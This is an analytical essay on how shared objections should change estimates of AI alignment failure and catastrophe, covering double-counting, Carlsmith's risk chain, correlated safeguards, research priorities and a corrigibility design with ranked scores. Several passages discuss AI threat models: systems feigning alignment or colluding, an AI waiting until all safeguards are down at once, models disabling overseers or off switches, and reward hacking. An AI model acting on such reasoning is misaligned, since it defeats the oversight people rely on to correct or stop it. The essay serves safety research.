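The history of antivirus software is less reassuring about catastrophe than about the theorem, because a vendor that misses a virus can study it and send out an update, and most infections do limited damage. Society could survive a miss rate of 55%, though it was bad for customers. If one missed AI could cause a permanent disaster, even a very low miss rate might be too high. The reason would be the harm a single failure could do, which is a separate fact about AI and not part of the proof.

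### Where the risk comes in

Rice's theorem is true whether or not there is a shared obstacle, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves u, the probability of such an obstacle, at 0.25. The theorem can still be news to someone who was counting on a perfect checker. Suppose a fourth scheme, D, trains many systems by any method and uses only those that a perfect checker approves. D cannot succeed as described, but the chances of schemes A, B and C are unchanged because they need no such checker. The theorem applies to every possible checker, but it counts only against alignment schemes that rely on a total guarantee.

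To raise u, a critic has to add that the hard cases will arise often, or that someone will look for them. The second claim is more plausible. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which aims for good average performance, with alignment research, which has to limit the worst outcomes while adversaries look for weaknesses. On that view, the 0.1% of cases that a system fails are more informative than its 99.9% score.

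A search can make a rare failure almost certain. Suppose a checker wrongly passes one harmful program in a million. Someone who submits a thousand random harmful programs has about a 0.1% chance of getting one through. With a million attempts the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is over 99.99%. An attacker who has the checker's code may not need to search, because the impossibility proof gives a method for building a program that defeats the checker.

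Yao argues that advanced AI should always count as this kind of adversary, because a powerful optimizer with the wrong goals will seek out the edge cases. That is a good reason for engineers to plan for the worst case, but it is nearly circular as an argument that alignment will fail, because it assumes the system already has the wrong goals. An aligned system would have no such reason to look for holes in the checker, though malicious users might still look for them, whatever the AI's goals.

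A gatekeeper that rejects every program it can't prove safe will keep out unsafe programs, even those written by a determined adversary, provided that the proofs cover the right property. It may also reject safe programs that it can't prove safe, which makes it less useful but no less safe. For AI systems, this loss of usefulness may be very large. Agarwal classifies all current methods of evaluating alignment as ones that can pass a misaligned system, so a developer who insisted on proof would have to reject today's leading models. The risk of using those models without proof depends on how many unproven systems would misbehave, and Rice's theorem holds whether none of them would or nearly all would.

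## How much a shared objection should raise the estimate of catastrophe

Unlike Rice's theorem, a good objection can be a reason to raise the estimate of risk. People usually see that the estimate should rise but misjudge by how much, because they forget how likely the obstacle already seemed, or how much else has to go wrong before a failed scheme becomes a catastrophe.

An objection with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds of an unsolved shared obstacle from 1:3 to 2:3, which raises its probability, u, from 0.25 to 0.40. Scheme A, which would succeed 60% of the time without such an obstacle, then has a 64% chance of failure instead of 55%. Other likelihood ratios give other results:

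| Likelihood ratio | Probability of a shared obstacle | A's chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 55% |
| 1.1 | 0.27 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.87 | 92% |

A's chance of failure rises by only 60% as much as u does, because an obstacle makes no difference in the 40% of cases where A would have failed anyway.

The starting probability also limits the change. With a ratio of 2, u can rise by at most about 17 percentage points, and it rises that much only if it starts near 0.41. Someone who starts at 0.02 should end at about 0.04, which adds roughly one point to A's chance of failure. Someone who starts at 0.90 should end at about 0.95, which adds three points. Going from 10% to 90% sure of a shared obstacle takes evidence with a ratio of 81. Few arguments about future technology are that strong, so anyone who moves that far after reading one essay has probably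 made a mistake.

### Counting the same difficulty twice

The easiest mistake is to count an objection that the starting estimate already included. Suppose someone has heard the objection and raised u to 0.40, then hears it again in an interview a year later. If they double the odds again, u becomes 0.57 and A's chance of failure becomes 74%, although they have learned nothing new.

Counting an objection twice is easiest with a borrowed estimate. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey of AI researchers, the median answer in 2023 put the chance of human extinction or something similar at 5%, or at 10% on one of the four versions of the question. A reader who starts from 5% and raises it because of an argument published in 2022 may be counting that argument twice, since some of the researchers had probably read it before they answered. Nobody knows how many had. You can check your own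 estimate by imagining that somebody publishes a decisive reply to the objection. If your estimate would fall, you have already counted the objection.

People also count one difficulty several times because critics have several names for it. If three phrasings each seem to have a ratio of 2, multiplying them gives 8, which would raise u to 0.73 and A's chance of failure to 84%. If all three express the same objection, the correct figures are still 0.40 and 64%.

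Overlap between objections can be hard to see. In their study of alignment techniques, Dung and Mai list dangerous generalization separately from systems that pretend to be aligned. Yet one of their examples of dangerous generalization is a system that learns from honesty training to pretend to be honest. A critic who raises both points against training on human feedback is therefore making two objections that are only partly independent.

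The second objection counts only for what it adds to the first, like a second test on the same blood sample. If what it adds has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the odds go from 2:3 to 3:3 and u rises from 0.40 to 0.50. If a single good reply would answer both objections, the second probably adds little.

### Schemes nobody has invented yet

The figure of 64% applies to developers who rely on A. The probability that A, B and C would all fail is lower, rising from about 37% to about 49% when the objection raises u to 0.40. Even these lower figures don't account for schemes that researchers may invent later.

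Suppose that, whenever A, B and C would all fail, there is a 20% chance that researchers develop a new scheme that works. If the new scheme can avoid the obstacle, the probability that nothing works is about 39% after the objection. If the objection covers every possible scheme, a new scheme helps only when A, B and C fail for reasons other than the obstacle, and the probability is about 47%. The scope of an objection can therefore matter a good deal to a forecast, even though it makes little difference to a choice among today's schemes.

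Optimists can double-count as well. Since u already allows for research that solves the obstacle in time, lowering the estimate further because "researchers will probably find a way round it" counts that research twice, unless the optimist means progress that u leaves out. A working scheme also helps only if developers choose it, so the result is still a failure if C would have worked but everybody used A.

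### From a failed scheme to a catastrophe

The best-known attempt to put numbers on the steps between a failed scheme and a catastrophe is now more than five years old. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He estimated the probability of each step toward a catastrophe by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

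| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | With alignment harder |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 60% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 40% |
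| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | about 5% | about 8% |

The last column shows what happens if an objection raises only the step about the difficulty of alignment. In a product, raising one factor by half raises the total by half, so the estimate goes from 5.1% to 7.7%. A change of 20 percentage points in one step has become a change of less than three points in the total. (Carlsmith's third step is not the same thing as u, and the 60% is only an illustration.)

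The later steps lower the estimate so much because Carlsmith saw many ways for people to recover. He expected warning shots, meaning smaller failures that come early enough to learn from. Companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. An AI that seeks power still needs computing resources, money and secrecy, and people may be trying to stop it. A trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. Serious incidents might also lead to recalls, new laws or international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power.

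But some objections undermine these reasons too. In Soares's sharp left turn, there may be no warning shots and little chance to correct anything. Somebody who raises the probability of the third step because of this objection should also raise the fourth and fifth. If those go from 65% to 75% and from 40% to 55%, the overall estimate is about 12%. If an objection instead shows that alignment is harder in a visible way, for example that a training method often produces openly disobedient systems, the later probabilities might stay the same or even fall.

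Carlsmith warned about this kind of error, noting that people may treat the premises as less correlated than they are because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones are really true. He also noted that a long list of premises can lower the estimate, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, though a short list can obscure how many things have to happen. Since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, he regarded the product as a lower bound, to which he would add perhaps a percentage point or two.

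It is also easy to double-count at the third step. Carlsmith reached 40% after considering how hard it is to understand what a system has learned, and how a system might actively deceive its developers. A critic who raises the figure because "nobody understands these systems" is counting the same difficulty twice.

In May 2022, Carlsmith changed his overall estimate to more than 10%, but his note doesn't say which steps he had changed. He had also said that the estimate would be higher for later dates, or if sufficiently advanced systems arrived. If someone treats the first two steps as certain and keeps his other figures, the estimate is about 10%, and raising the third step to 60% brings it to about 15%. The same objection then adds five points instead of just under three, because less of the argument is in doubt.

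All this assumes that the problem is best framed as a chain of things that must go wrong. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that this framing may bias estimates downward, and that it would be better to start from what humanity has to achieve to become safe. Soares had a similar concern. Suppose that lasting safety requires a scheme that works, developers who all use it, and enough stability for it to keep working, each with a probability of 80%. The chance of falling short is then 49%. If an objection lowers the first probability to 60%, the chance of falling short rises 13 points to 62%. Falling short of lasting safety is not the same as catastrophe, though, so this approach also requires an estimate of how often one leads to the other.

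A more recent estimate does start with survival. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity could avoid destruction by AI. Scientific barriers may keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If neither happens, the systems' goals may keep them from destroying us, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the calculation multiplies the chance that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

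If each of the four survival stories has a 50% chance of success, the risk is 6.25%. At 10% each, the risk is about 66%, and at 90% it is one in ten thousand. Cappelen and colleagues think optimism as strong as 90% is inappropriate and that the risk is significant, for example at least 5%. Their estimate isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's because it covers a few thousand years and counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction.

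A shared objection to alignment schemes applies to the third layer. If that layer consists of scheme A and each of the other three succeeds half the time, the objection raises the estimated risk of catastrophe from 6.9% to 8%. But the obstacle might also weaken the fourth layer by making dangerous systems look harmless. If people miss half of these systems when A fails for its own reasons, but 80% when the shared obstacle causes the failure, the objection raises the estimate from about 9% to 11%.

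These changes are small compared with the gap between one in ten thousand and 66%. An objection with a ratio of 2 matters little to someone who can't decide whether the four layers are mostly reliable or mostly useless, but it matters more to someone who has already narrowed the range.

### When safeguards fail together

An objection can also raise the estimated risk of catastrophe without making any single safeguard look worse, if it shows that several safeguards would fail for the same reason. Engineers call this common-cause failure.

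This matters because leading AI companies don't plan to rely on one scheme. Foom, an online magazine, reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published documents that mention "defense in depth", the practice of using several protections so that the others still work if one fails. Nuclear engineers and many other people who manage dangerous technology also use this approach.

Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so the last nine add nothing, and a single safeguard that failed 1% of the time would be better.

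Real safeguards probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose there are three of them, and a common cause defeats all three 5% of the time. If each still fails 10% of the time overall, its separate failure rate when there is no common cause must be about 5.3%, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10. The probability that all three fail is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501.

That is about 5%, against 0.1% if they were independent. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause. The next table keeps each safeguard's overall failure rate at 10% and varies only how much of it is shared:

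| Probability of the common cause | Three safeguards all fail | Ten safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Once there is a common cause, seven more safeguards hardly help. Making each safeguard more reliable against its own separate faults hardly helps either.

An objection that moves someone from the second row to the third multiplies their estimate of the risk of total failure by about five. The failure rate of each safeguard stays the same, so someone who looked at each one separately would see no new reason to worry. A person who already expected all the safeguards to fail together has no reason to raise their estimate when a critic points out that they share a weakness.

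The same error arises with schemes A, B and C. After accounting for the objection, their chances of failure are 64%, 73% and 82%. Multiplying these gives a 38% chance that all three fail, but the true probability is 49%, because the shared obstacle contributes to all three figures. Before the objection, multiplying would have given 28%, when the true probability was 37%.

### How much real techniques share

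Dung and Mai's table of judgments is the best attempt so far to find out which alignment techniques share weaknesses. They first posted their analysis in October 2025 and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. The table covers seven techniques and seven conditions that could make them fail. The techniques are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system, debate, representation engineering, Scientist AI and iterated amplification. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, developers train a stronger AI on the combined results, and the process repeats.

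| Condition | Techniques affected | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training generalizes in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Systems learn early on to pretend to be aligned | 4 | 0 |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes misbehavior everywhere | 4 | 0 |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude | 3 | 1 |
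| Developers won't accept the cost | 2 | 1 |

Dangerous generalization comes closest to a universal objection, but no condition clearly affects all seven.

A few of the table's entries don't match the text. The table lists iterated amplification as safe from both pretense and collusion, but in the text Dung and Mai say it may be prone to both. They also mark the effect of sudden jumps on Scientist AI as unclear in the table, but call such jumps a failure mode in the text. If the table followed the text, the counts for pretense and for extreme or sudden progress would rise from four to five, and the count for collusion from three to four. There would still be nothing that affects all seven.

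However, two conditions can together threaten all seven techniques even if neither does so alone. The first is that alignment training generalizes dangerously, which would threaten every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, so the second condition is that developers don't want to pay for it. Suppose these conditions are independent, with probabilities of 30% and 70% respectively. There is then a 21% chance that all seven techniques are at risk at once, which a critic looking only for a single shared flaw would miss.

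A technique exposed to a failure mode may still work, because Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. That chance could be 5% or 95%, so we can't infer a probability of joint failure from their exploratory table. They also leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which developers could add to any of the seven techniques and which might fail for different reasons.

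In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson measured whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a version of the same program, which used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programmers didn't communicate, but their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They used 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed an initial screening. In 429 of a million random tests, at least two programs failed. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened in about 115 tests. Programs written in different languages, and by different companies' agents, often had the same few bugs,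 mostly where the instructions were difficult or ambiguous.

Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let each group decide by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and more than two thirds of the groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, however, a group would have averaged less than one failure in a million tests.

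These numbers don't carry over to alignment, since a missile program and an alignment scheme have little in common. But it is worrying that programs written separately failed together where their shared instructions were unclear, because every alignment scheme has to work from some imperfect account of what people want.

Using AI to check AI may also make failures more alike. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines the use of similar models to write, defend and test software, where the tester may overlook flaws the writer introduced. The paper cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favors models similar to itself. If this trend continues, ten AI overseers would provide less protection than ten independent ones, and the difference would grow over time.

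### An adversary that can wait

A commenter on Foom's article about Dung and Mai thought that studying these correlations was beside the point. The commenter argued that an intelligent adversary could make normally unrelated failures coincide, so methods from nuclear engineering give a false sense of safety. The article's author accepted the criticism as valid.

The criticism is right about some safeguards. Suppose three safeguards are each out of action on one day in ten, at random and independently of one another. All three are then down together on only one day in a thousand, but this doesn't protect anyone from an AI that can tell when it happens and is willing to wait. Such an AI would have about a two in three chance of finding such a day within three years.

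The 10% might mean the chance that a safeguard doesn't work against this system at all. If so, three independent safeguards leave a 0.1% chance that none of them works, and waiting doesn't change that. An AI may also not know which safeguards people are using, and probing them could expose it. Independent safeguards are therefore still useful against an adversary, but less so than they would be otherwise. How much less depends largely on what the system can learn about them.

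Independence matters just as much for research. Soares doubts that the work on natural abstractions will succeed, but says that if he could say the same of a hundred "pretty-uncorrelated agendas" with two hundred people working on them, he would start to think the odds might be favorable. If each agenda had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87%. If there were also a 40% chance of an obstacle that defeats them all, that figure would fall to 52%, and even a thousand such agendas could not raise it above 60%. If Soares is right that most researchers are missing the central problem, most of their agendas will fail for the same reason.

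## What a shared objection implies for research priorities

If most research agendas would fail for the same reason, it may seem obvious that researchers should drop them and work on that reason. The arithmetic is less one-sided. Scheme A succeeds with probability (1 − u) × q, where u is the probability of an unsolved shared obstacle and q is A's chance of success without one. Adding five percentage points to q is worth (1 − u) × 0.05. Taking five points off u is worth 0.05 × q. (Research can't change whether an obstacle exists, but it can change whether the obstacle is still unsolved when developers use A.) With A's q of 0.60, the two gains are:

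| u | Five points added to q | Five points taken off u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (before the objection) | 0.038 | 0.03 |
| 0.40 (after the objection) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

A shared objection makes improving A less valuable but doesn't change the value of working on the obstacle. The obstacle is the better target when q is greater than 1 − u. For scheme C, where q is only 0.30, lowering u by five points is worth only 0.015, because removing the obstacle doesn't help much if the scheme is otherwise poor.

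These figures don't reflect how hard each improvement is. Suppose a team could add five points to q in one year but would need five years to take one point off u. A year spent on A would be worth 25 times as much as a year spent on the obstacle at u = 0.40, and still about eight times as much at u = 0.80.

On the other hand, work on the shared obstacle helps whichever scheme developers end up using. If they will use A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, adding five percentage points to A's q raises the overall chance of success by 0.015 once the objection is taken into account, while lowering u by five points raises it by about 0.025.

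The figures also depend on the assumption that people will build the system anyway. If they can decline, and declining is worth 0.40, then declining is better than A, which is worth 0.36 after the objection. Either improvement alone raises A to 0.39, still less than declining is worth. Both together raise it to about 0.42, which makes building the better choice.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

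Nobody knows, even to the nearest factor of ten, how many years of work it would take to overcome a shared obstacle. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to handle such cases in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, published by the Global Priorities Project in 2014. He assumes that a problem is solved once total effort reaches some threshold, and that we have no idea how high the threshold is. Each doubling of total effort then has about the same chance of being the one that solves the problem.

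For example, suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years. Going from 100 to 200 has a 7.5% chance of solving the problem, and so does going from 500,000 to 1,000,000. The first doubling takes 100 researcher-years and the second takes 500,000, so each researcher-year is far more likely to solve the problem while it is still neglected.

In a follow-up, Cotton-Barratt turns this into an estimate of what one more unit of effort is worth:

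value = p × B / (z × ln(y/z)).

Here B is the benefit of a solution, z is the effort spent so far, and p is the probability of a solution by the time total effort reaches y. The result depends on the logarithm of the problem's difficulty, so even a large error in estimating the difficulty changes the result only modestly.

Suppose 1,000 researcher-years have gone into scheme A, and researchers expect to perfect it by the time the total reaches 10,000. Only 100 have gone into the shared obstacle, which might take 1,000,000. Assume that success at either would be equally valuable, and that success is equally likely to come in each tenfold increase in total effort. The obstacle might need four such increases and scheme A only one, which divides the value of working on the obstacle by four. But because the obstacle has had a tenth of the effort, an extra year on it is a ten times larger proportional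 increase, which multiplies the value by ten. A year on the obstacle is therefore worth 2.5 times as much as a year on scheme A. If the obstacle has only a 40% chance of being soluble, the two are worth the same.

Cotton-Barratt says difficulty matters a great deal when a problem is probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, or when nobody can solve it soon, like sending people to other stars. A critic who presents a shared obstacle as almost impossible to overcome is therefore giving a reason not to work on it. Failed attempts should also lower our estimate of the chance that an obstacle is soluble. If that chance starts at 50%, and researchers cover the first quarter of the difficulty range from 100 to 1,000,000 without success, it falls to 43%.

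The result also depends on how we classify past work. If much of the past work on alignment counts as work on the obstacle, bringing its total to 1,000 researcher-years as well, a year on A becomes three times as valuable as a year on the obstacle. This keeps the upper limit of 1,000,000 and ignores the risk that the obstacle is insoluble. The formula is most useful for showing that "this is much harder" is a weaker reason to avoid a problem than it sounds.

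### Attacking the obstacle

John Wentworth makes a more general case for working on what many plans have in common. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, he imagines someone in 1940 who wants to build an electronic amplifier out of solid materials. All attempts so far had failed, and it wasn't clear which assumption was to blame. Wentworth would have worked on "robust bottlenecks", subproblems that block many routes to a goal, instead of committing to one design. He would have found ways to build prototypes quickly, even from odd materials, and to see the electric fields and charges inside them. When a result looked strange, he would have tracked down the variables that produced it. This might have drawn attention to the purity of the silicon and to the surfaces where different materials meet, both of which turned out to be crucial.

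Wentworth expects these subproblems to also block routes nobody has thought of yet. A bottleneck under many different assumptions is more likely to be one under the assumptions that turn out to be true. If nine out of ten known routes run into a subproblem, a standard rule of thumb gives the next route about an 83% chance of running into it too. That estimate assumes the known routes are a random sample of all routes, which they aren't, because the people who thought of them often read the same papers. A subproblem may look universal only because of assumptions those people share.

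Wentworth's own choice of bottleneck is the question of which concepts different minds would share, which is behind his work on natural abstractions. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he argues that very different routes to alignment run into this question, including interpretability and a mathematical theory of agents. In interpretability, researchers who assume from the start that single neurons are a network's units of meaning find that one neuron responds to several unrelated things, which Wentworth takes as a sign that they have picked the wrong units. In a theory of agents, defining something that reliably copies itself, as a bacterium does, requires saying what makes one thing a copy of another, and he reckons that this is about 80% of the problem.

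His plans later changed, which gave the approach a small test. He had meant to aim an AI at human values, but came to think that corrigibility, meaning that the AI lets people correct it or switch it off, was probably a better target. His research stayed much the same because both goals faced the same bottleneck. He also notes that Christiano and Scott Garrabrant reached similar questions from different research agendas. Alignment researchers follow each other's work, so this is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

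However, a problem may block every scheme because it is so hard. MIRI, which has long worked on problems it thinks every scheme must face, concluded that the research push it began in 2017 had largely failed. In its 2024 strategy update, it expected to give policy and communications a higher priority than research. One institute's failure suggests that these problems could take a long time to solve, though it doesn't show that they are insoluble. Computer scientists often make progress on an intractable general problem by solving a special case, and someone who works only on general problems gives up that option. The amplifier example is also less encouraging than it looks, since Wentworth chose those bottlenecks in hindsight.

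### Working as if the obstacle were absent

Another response is to assume there is no shared obstacle and keep improving schemes, because if there is one the work is wasted anyway. This reasoning is sound for someone deciding whether to spend a year on scheme A or scheme B, since the probability of no shared obstacle, 1 − u, multiplies the expected value of both and cancels in the comparison.

The post *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* offers an attractive way to think about this. In card games, an out is a card that would rescue a losing hand. A player with two outs among 46 unseen cards has about a 4% chance of drawing one next. If nothing else can win, the player should make the play that wins if an out comes, even without believing that one will.

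The post is a reply to Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity", from April 2022. Yudkowsky warns about people who meet one discouraging fact after another and say each time that if it is true they are doomed, so they may as well assume it is false. He thinks that even if the argument from expected value were valid, it would allow only one such assumption, but in practice people make several and don't keep count.

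If a plan needs three convenient assumptions, and each has an independent 50% chance of being true, the plan has a 12.5% chance of applying to the real world. Work that would raise the probability of success by eight points if all three held therefore raises the expected probability by one point. A duller project that adds two points without any of those assumptions is twice as good. With five assumptions, the plan's chance of applying falls to about 3%.

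Multiplying like this can give too low an estimate, because convenient assumptions often go together. If alignment turns out to be easy in one way, it may well be easy in others. Suppose the first of three assumptions has a 50% chance of being true, and each of the other two has an 80% chance once the earlier ones are true. The chance that all three are true is then 32% instead of 12.5%. A researcher who relies on several assumptions should therefore estimate how likely they are to all be true before becoming attached to the plan.

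Yudkowsky also worries that desperate schemes take people and money away from work that would help in the world as it is. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because something unexpectedly went well and people were in a position to use it. A card player can count the cards that would save a hand, and a bold play loses nothing if the hand is otherwise lost. But researchers can't list all the ways things might go well, and a drastic plan that bets on one of them may ruin several others.

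Assuming the obstacle away is most clearly a mistake when a researcher is comparing work on a scheme with work on the obstacle. That assumption sets u to zero, which makes a five-point increase in q look worth 0.05 instead of 0.03 and makes work on the obstacle look pointless.

### Finding out whether the obstacle is real

Researchers could try to measure u instead of guessing at it. The experiment in the earlier example has a 70% chance of a worrying result if there is a shared obstacle and a 20% chance if there isn't. If u starts at 0.40, there is a 40% chance of a worrying result, which would raise u to 0.70, and a 60% chance of a reassuring one, which would lower it to 0.20.

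This is valuable to someone who can still decide not to build. Without the experiment, the best choice after the objection is not to build, which is worth 0.40. After a worrying result, that is still the best choice. After a reassuring one, building with A is worth 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. The average is

0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.48 = 0.448,

so the experiment is worth 0.048. An experiment that settled the matter completely would be worth 0.12.

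The experiment is worth much less to someone who will build with A regardless and is only deciding what to work on. After a worrying result, this person should work on the obstacle, where five points are worth 0.03. After a reassuring one, they should work on A, where five points are worth 0.04. On average, five points are worth 0.036 with the experiment, compared with 0.03 without it. So an experiment that is hardly worth running for a laboratory already committed to building a system can still be well worth running for a government deciding whether to permit it.

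A weak experiment may be worth nothing even to the government. If the chance of a worrying result is 40% when there is an obstacle and 30% when there isn't, a reassuring result lowers u only to 0.36. Building with A is then worth 0.38, which is still less than 0.40, so the best choice is the same whichever result the experiment gives.

To test for a shared obstacle, researchers could take copies of one model, align each with a different scheme and raise their abilities in small steps inside a secure environment. At every step, each copy would get a chance to disable its overseer that it had not been capable of taking before. If all the copies began to do so at about the same level of ability, that would point to a shared obstacle. If only some did, the objection would be a discriminating one, and the experiment would help choose a scheme. (The worked examples of failure that Christiano asked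 for would be a cheaper kind of evidence.)

Dung and Mai support this sort of work, since they call how systems generalize from alignment training one of the most pressing research areas.

But a scheme's failure doesn't show what caused it. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models a researcher who can try several approaches without knowing which are valid or how hard the problem is. When an attempt fails, the approach may be wrong or the problem may just be hard. The best policy is sometimes to return to an abandoned approach, which would never make sense in the model if the difficulty were known.

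Suppose approach X has a 60% chance of being valid and approach Y has a 50% chance, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach succeeds within a year 80% of the time on an easy problem and 10% of the time on a hard one. After a year without success, the chance that X is valid falls to 45%, so researchers switch to Y. If Y also fails for a year, the problem is now 74% likely to be hard. X's earlier failure is then weaker evidence against it, and its chance of being valid rises to 49%, above Y's, which has fallen to 39%. Similarly, if several schemes fail and someone later finds and removes a shared obstacle, researchers should reconsider the schemes they abandoned.

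Some obstacles may also be impossible to test for safely. In Soares's sharp left turn, systems behave well at every level of ability at which people can still contain them, so a reassuring result would be weak evidence that the obstacle is absent. The experiment's 20% and 70% figures have to come from a theory of how the obstacle works, and critics who think it appears only after containment is no longer possible will dispute them.

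There may be no fixed fact to discover. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* summarizes an October 2025 talk in which Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, described two possible worlds. In "Adversaria", alignment is a security problem with an opponent. In "Basinland", it is a navigation problem in which developers have to steer training toward a region where good behavior is stable. Irving says that nobody knows which world this is, and that how people train and deploy AI may affect the answer. If it does, an experiment on one training method gives little evidence about u under another, but developers might be able to fix a problem it finds.

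### Leaving the class the objection covers

When an objection applies only to schemes with a certain feature, researchers can look for a scheme without that feature. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has built a research program on this approach. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment* (2025), he first looks for barriers that hold under ideal conditions and then designs systems to avoid them. He reasons that if something is too inefficient even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, nobody should rely on it in practice.

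Nayebi treats alignment as a conversation. A group of N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages until they probably almost agree about M objectives. In the worst case, the number of bits they have to exchange grows at least in proportion to M × N², so doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. For some broad kinds of conversation, the number of bits also grows with D, the number of situations that could arise in the task. A task with a hundred yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ of them. If the agents have limited computing power, the number of steps can grow exponentially with D, and in one of Nayebi's examples reaching agreement could take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

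Nayebi concludes that aligning an AI with all human values won't work and that some reward hacking is inevitable in large environments. He doesn't conclude that alignment is hopeless. Developers can choose a few values suited to a particular setting and concentrate testing on the situations where a mistake would be most serious. For a more general goal, he proposes corrigibility, because people who disagree about ethics might still agree that humans should be able to switch an AI off.

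Even this runs into a barrier if the AI has a single score to maximize. Suppose disabling the off switch costs it 100 points, but carrying on with its task would earn 150. It will disable the switch. A bigger penalty only postpones the problem, since a big enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. Nayebi therefore gives the AI five separate scores in a strict order:

1. Defer to the human.
2. Keep the off switch working.
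3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that would change what people can do later.
5. Do the task.

A later score matters only if the earlier scores are tied, just as the second letter matters in alphabetical order only if the first letters are the same. No amount of success at the task can therefore make up for interfering with the off switch. Nayebi proves that in a simplified model of an AI with an off switch, the best policy under these scores is corrigible, whatever the human does.

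The barrier was real, and finding it showed him where to look, which is the strongest argument for this response. But a design that escapes one objection can still face others. A real system would have to learn the five scores from data, and what it learns might fail to carry over to new situations, just as other alignment training might. Nayebi leaves open whether developers can collect enough data to teach the scores reliably and whether the system would still perform well. A strict ranking of the scores can also make a system too cautious. It has to choose a useless action over a useful one that adds a one-in-a-billion risk to the off switch. Nayebi's agent waits for approval by default, and he suggests training it to recognize a list of permitted actions so that it isn't always waiting.

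Corrigibility also shifts some of the responsibility to people. Nayebi notes that it may not benefit people if the AI's overseers aren't vigilant, and that an AI that overrides the off switch could sometimes serve them better. Leaving the original class therefore does little for anyone worried about careless or malicious overseers.

### Preferring schemes that fail for different reasons

Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often put techniques whose failures are least correlated with the others' ahead of techniques that are more reliable but fail in the same conditions. Suppose that developers already use A, that they can add one more scheme, and that either scheme would be enough to keep the system safe. After the objection, with u = 0.40, the choices might be:

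| Second scheme | Chance of success alone | Chance together with A |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.36 |
| B, if it works in only 10% of A's own failures | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| C, if its own failures are independent of A's | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| E, a weak scheme that the obstacle doesn't affect | 0.15 | 0.46 |

Scheme E is the best addition, even though it is the worst scheme on its own. It works only 15% of the time, but it is equally likely to work whether or not the obstacle is present. A funder who ranked B, C and E separately would choose B, which adds the least for the money.

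Dung and Mai suggest two lines of work besides the study of generalization. One is to develop schemes that depart from today's methods. In theory, Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes. They think Scientist AI is the more tractable of the two because it doesn't depend on people labeling data and has no obvious ceiling on its performance. Private companies probably won't pay for it, but a publicly funded project might. The other is political action to make developers more willing and able to accept the costs of safety, which would help any expensive scheme.

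The other is to combine debate with representation engineering. In Dung and Mai's table of failure modes, dangerous generalization is the only condition that clearly threatens both. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or how to fit it into companies' current training methods. Dung and Mai would like the leading companies to study this, including whether a small amount of debate early in training would prevent deception. If it did, developers could add representation engineering afterwards.

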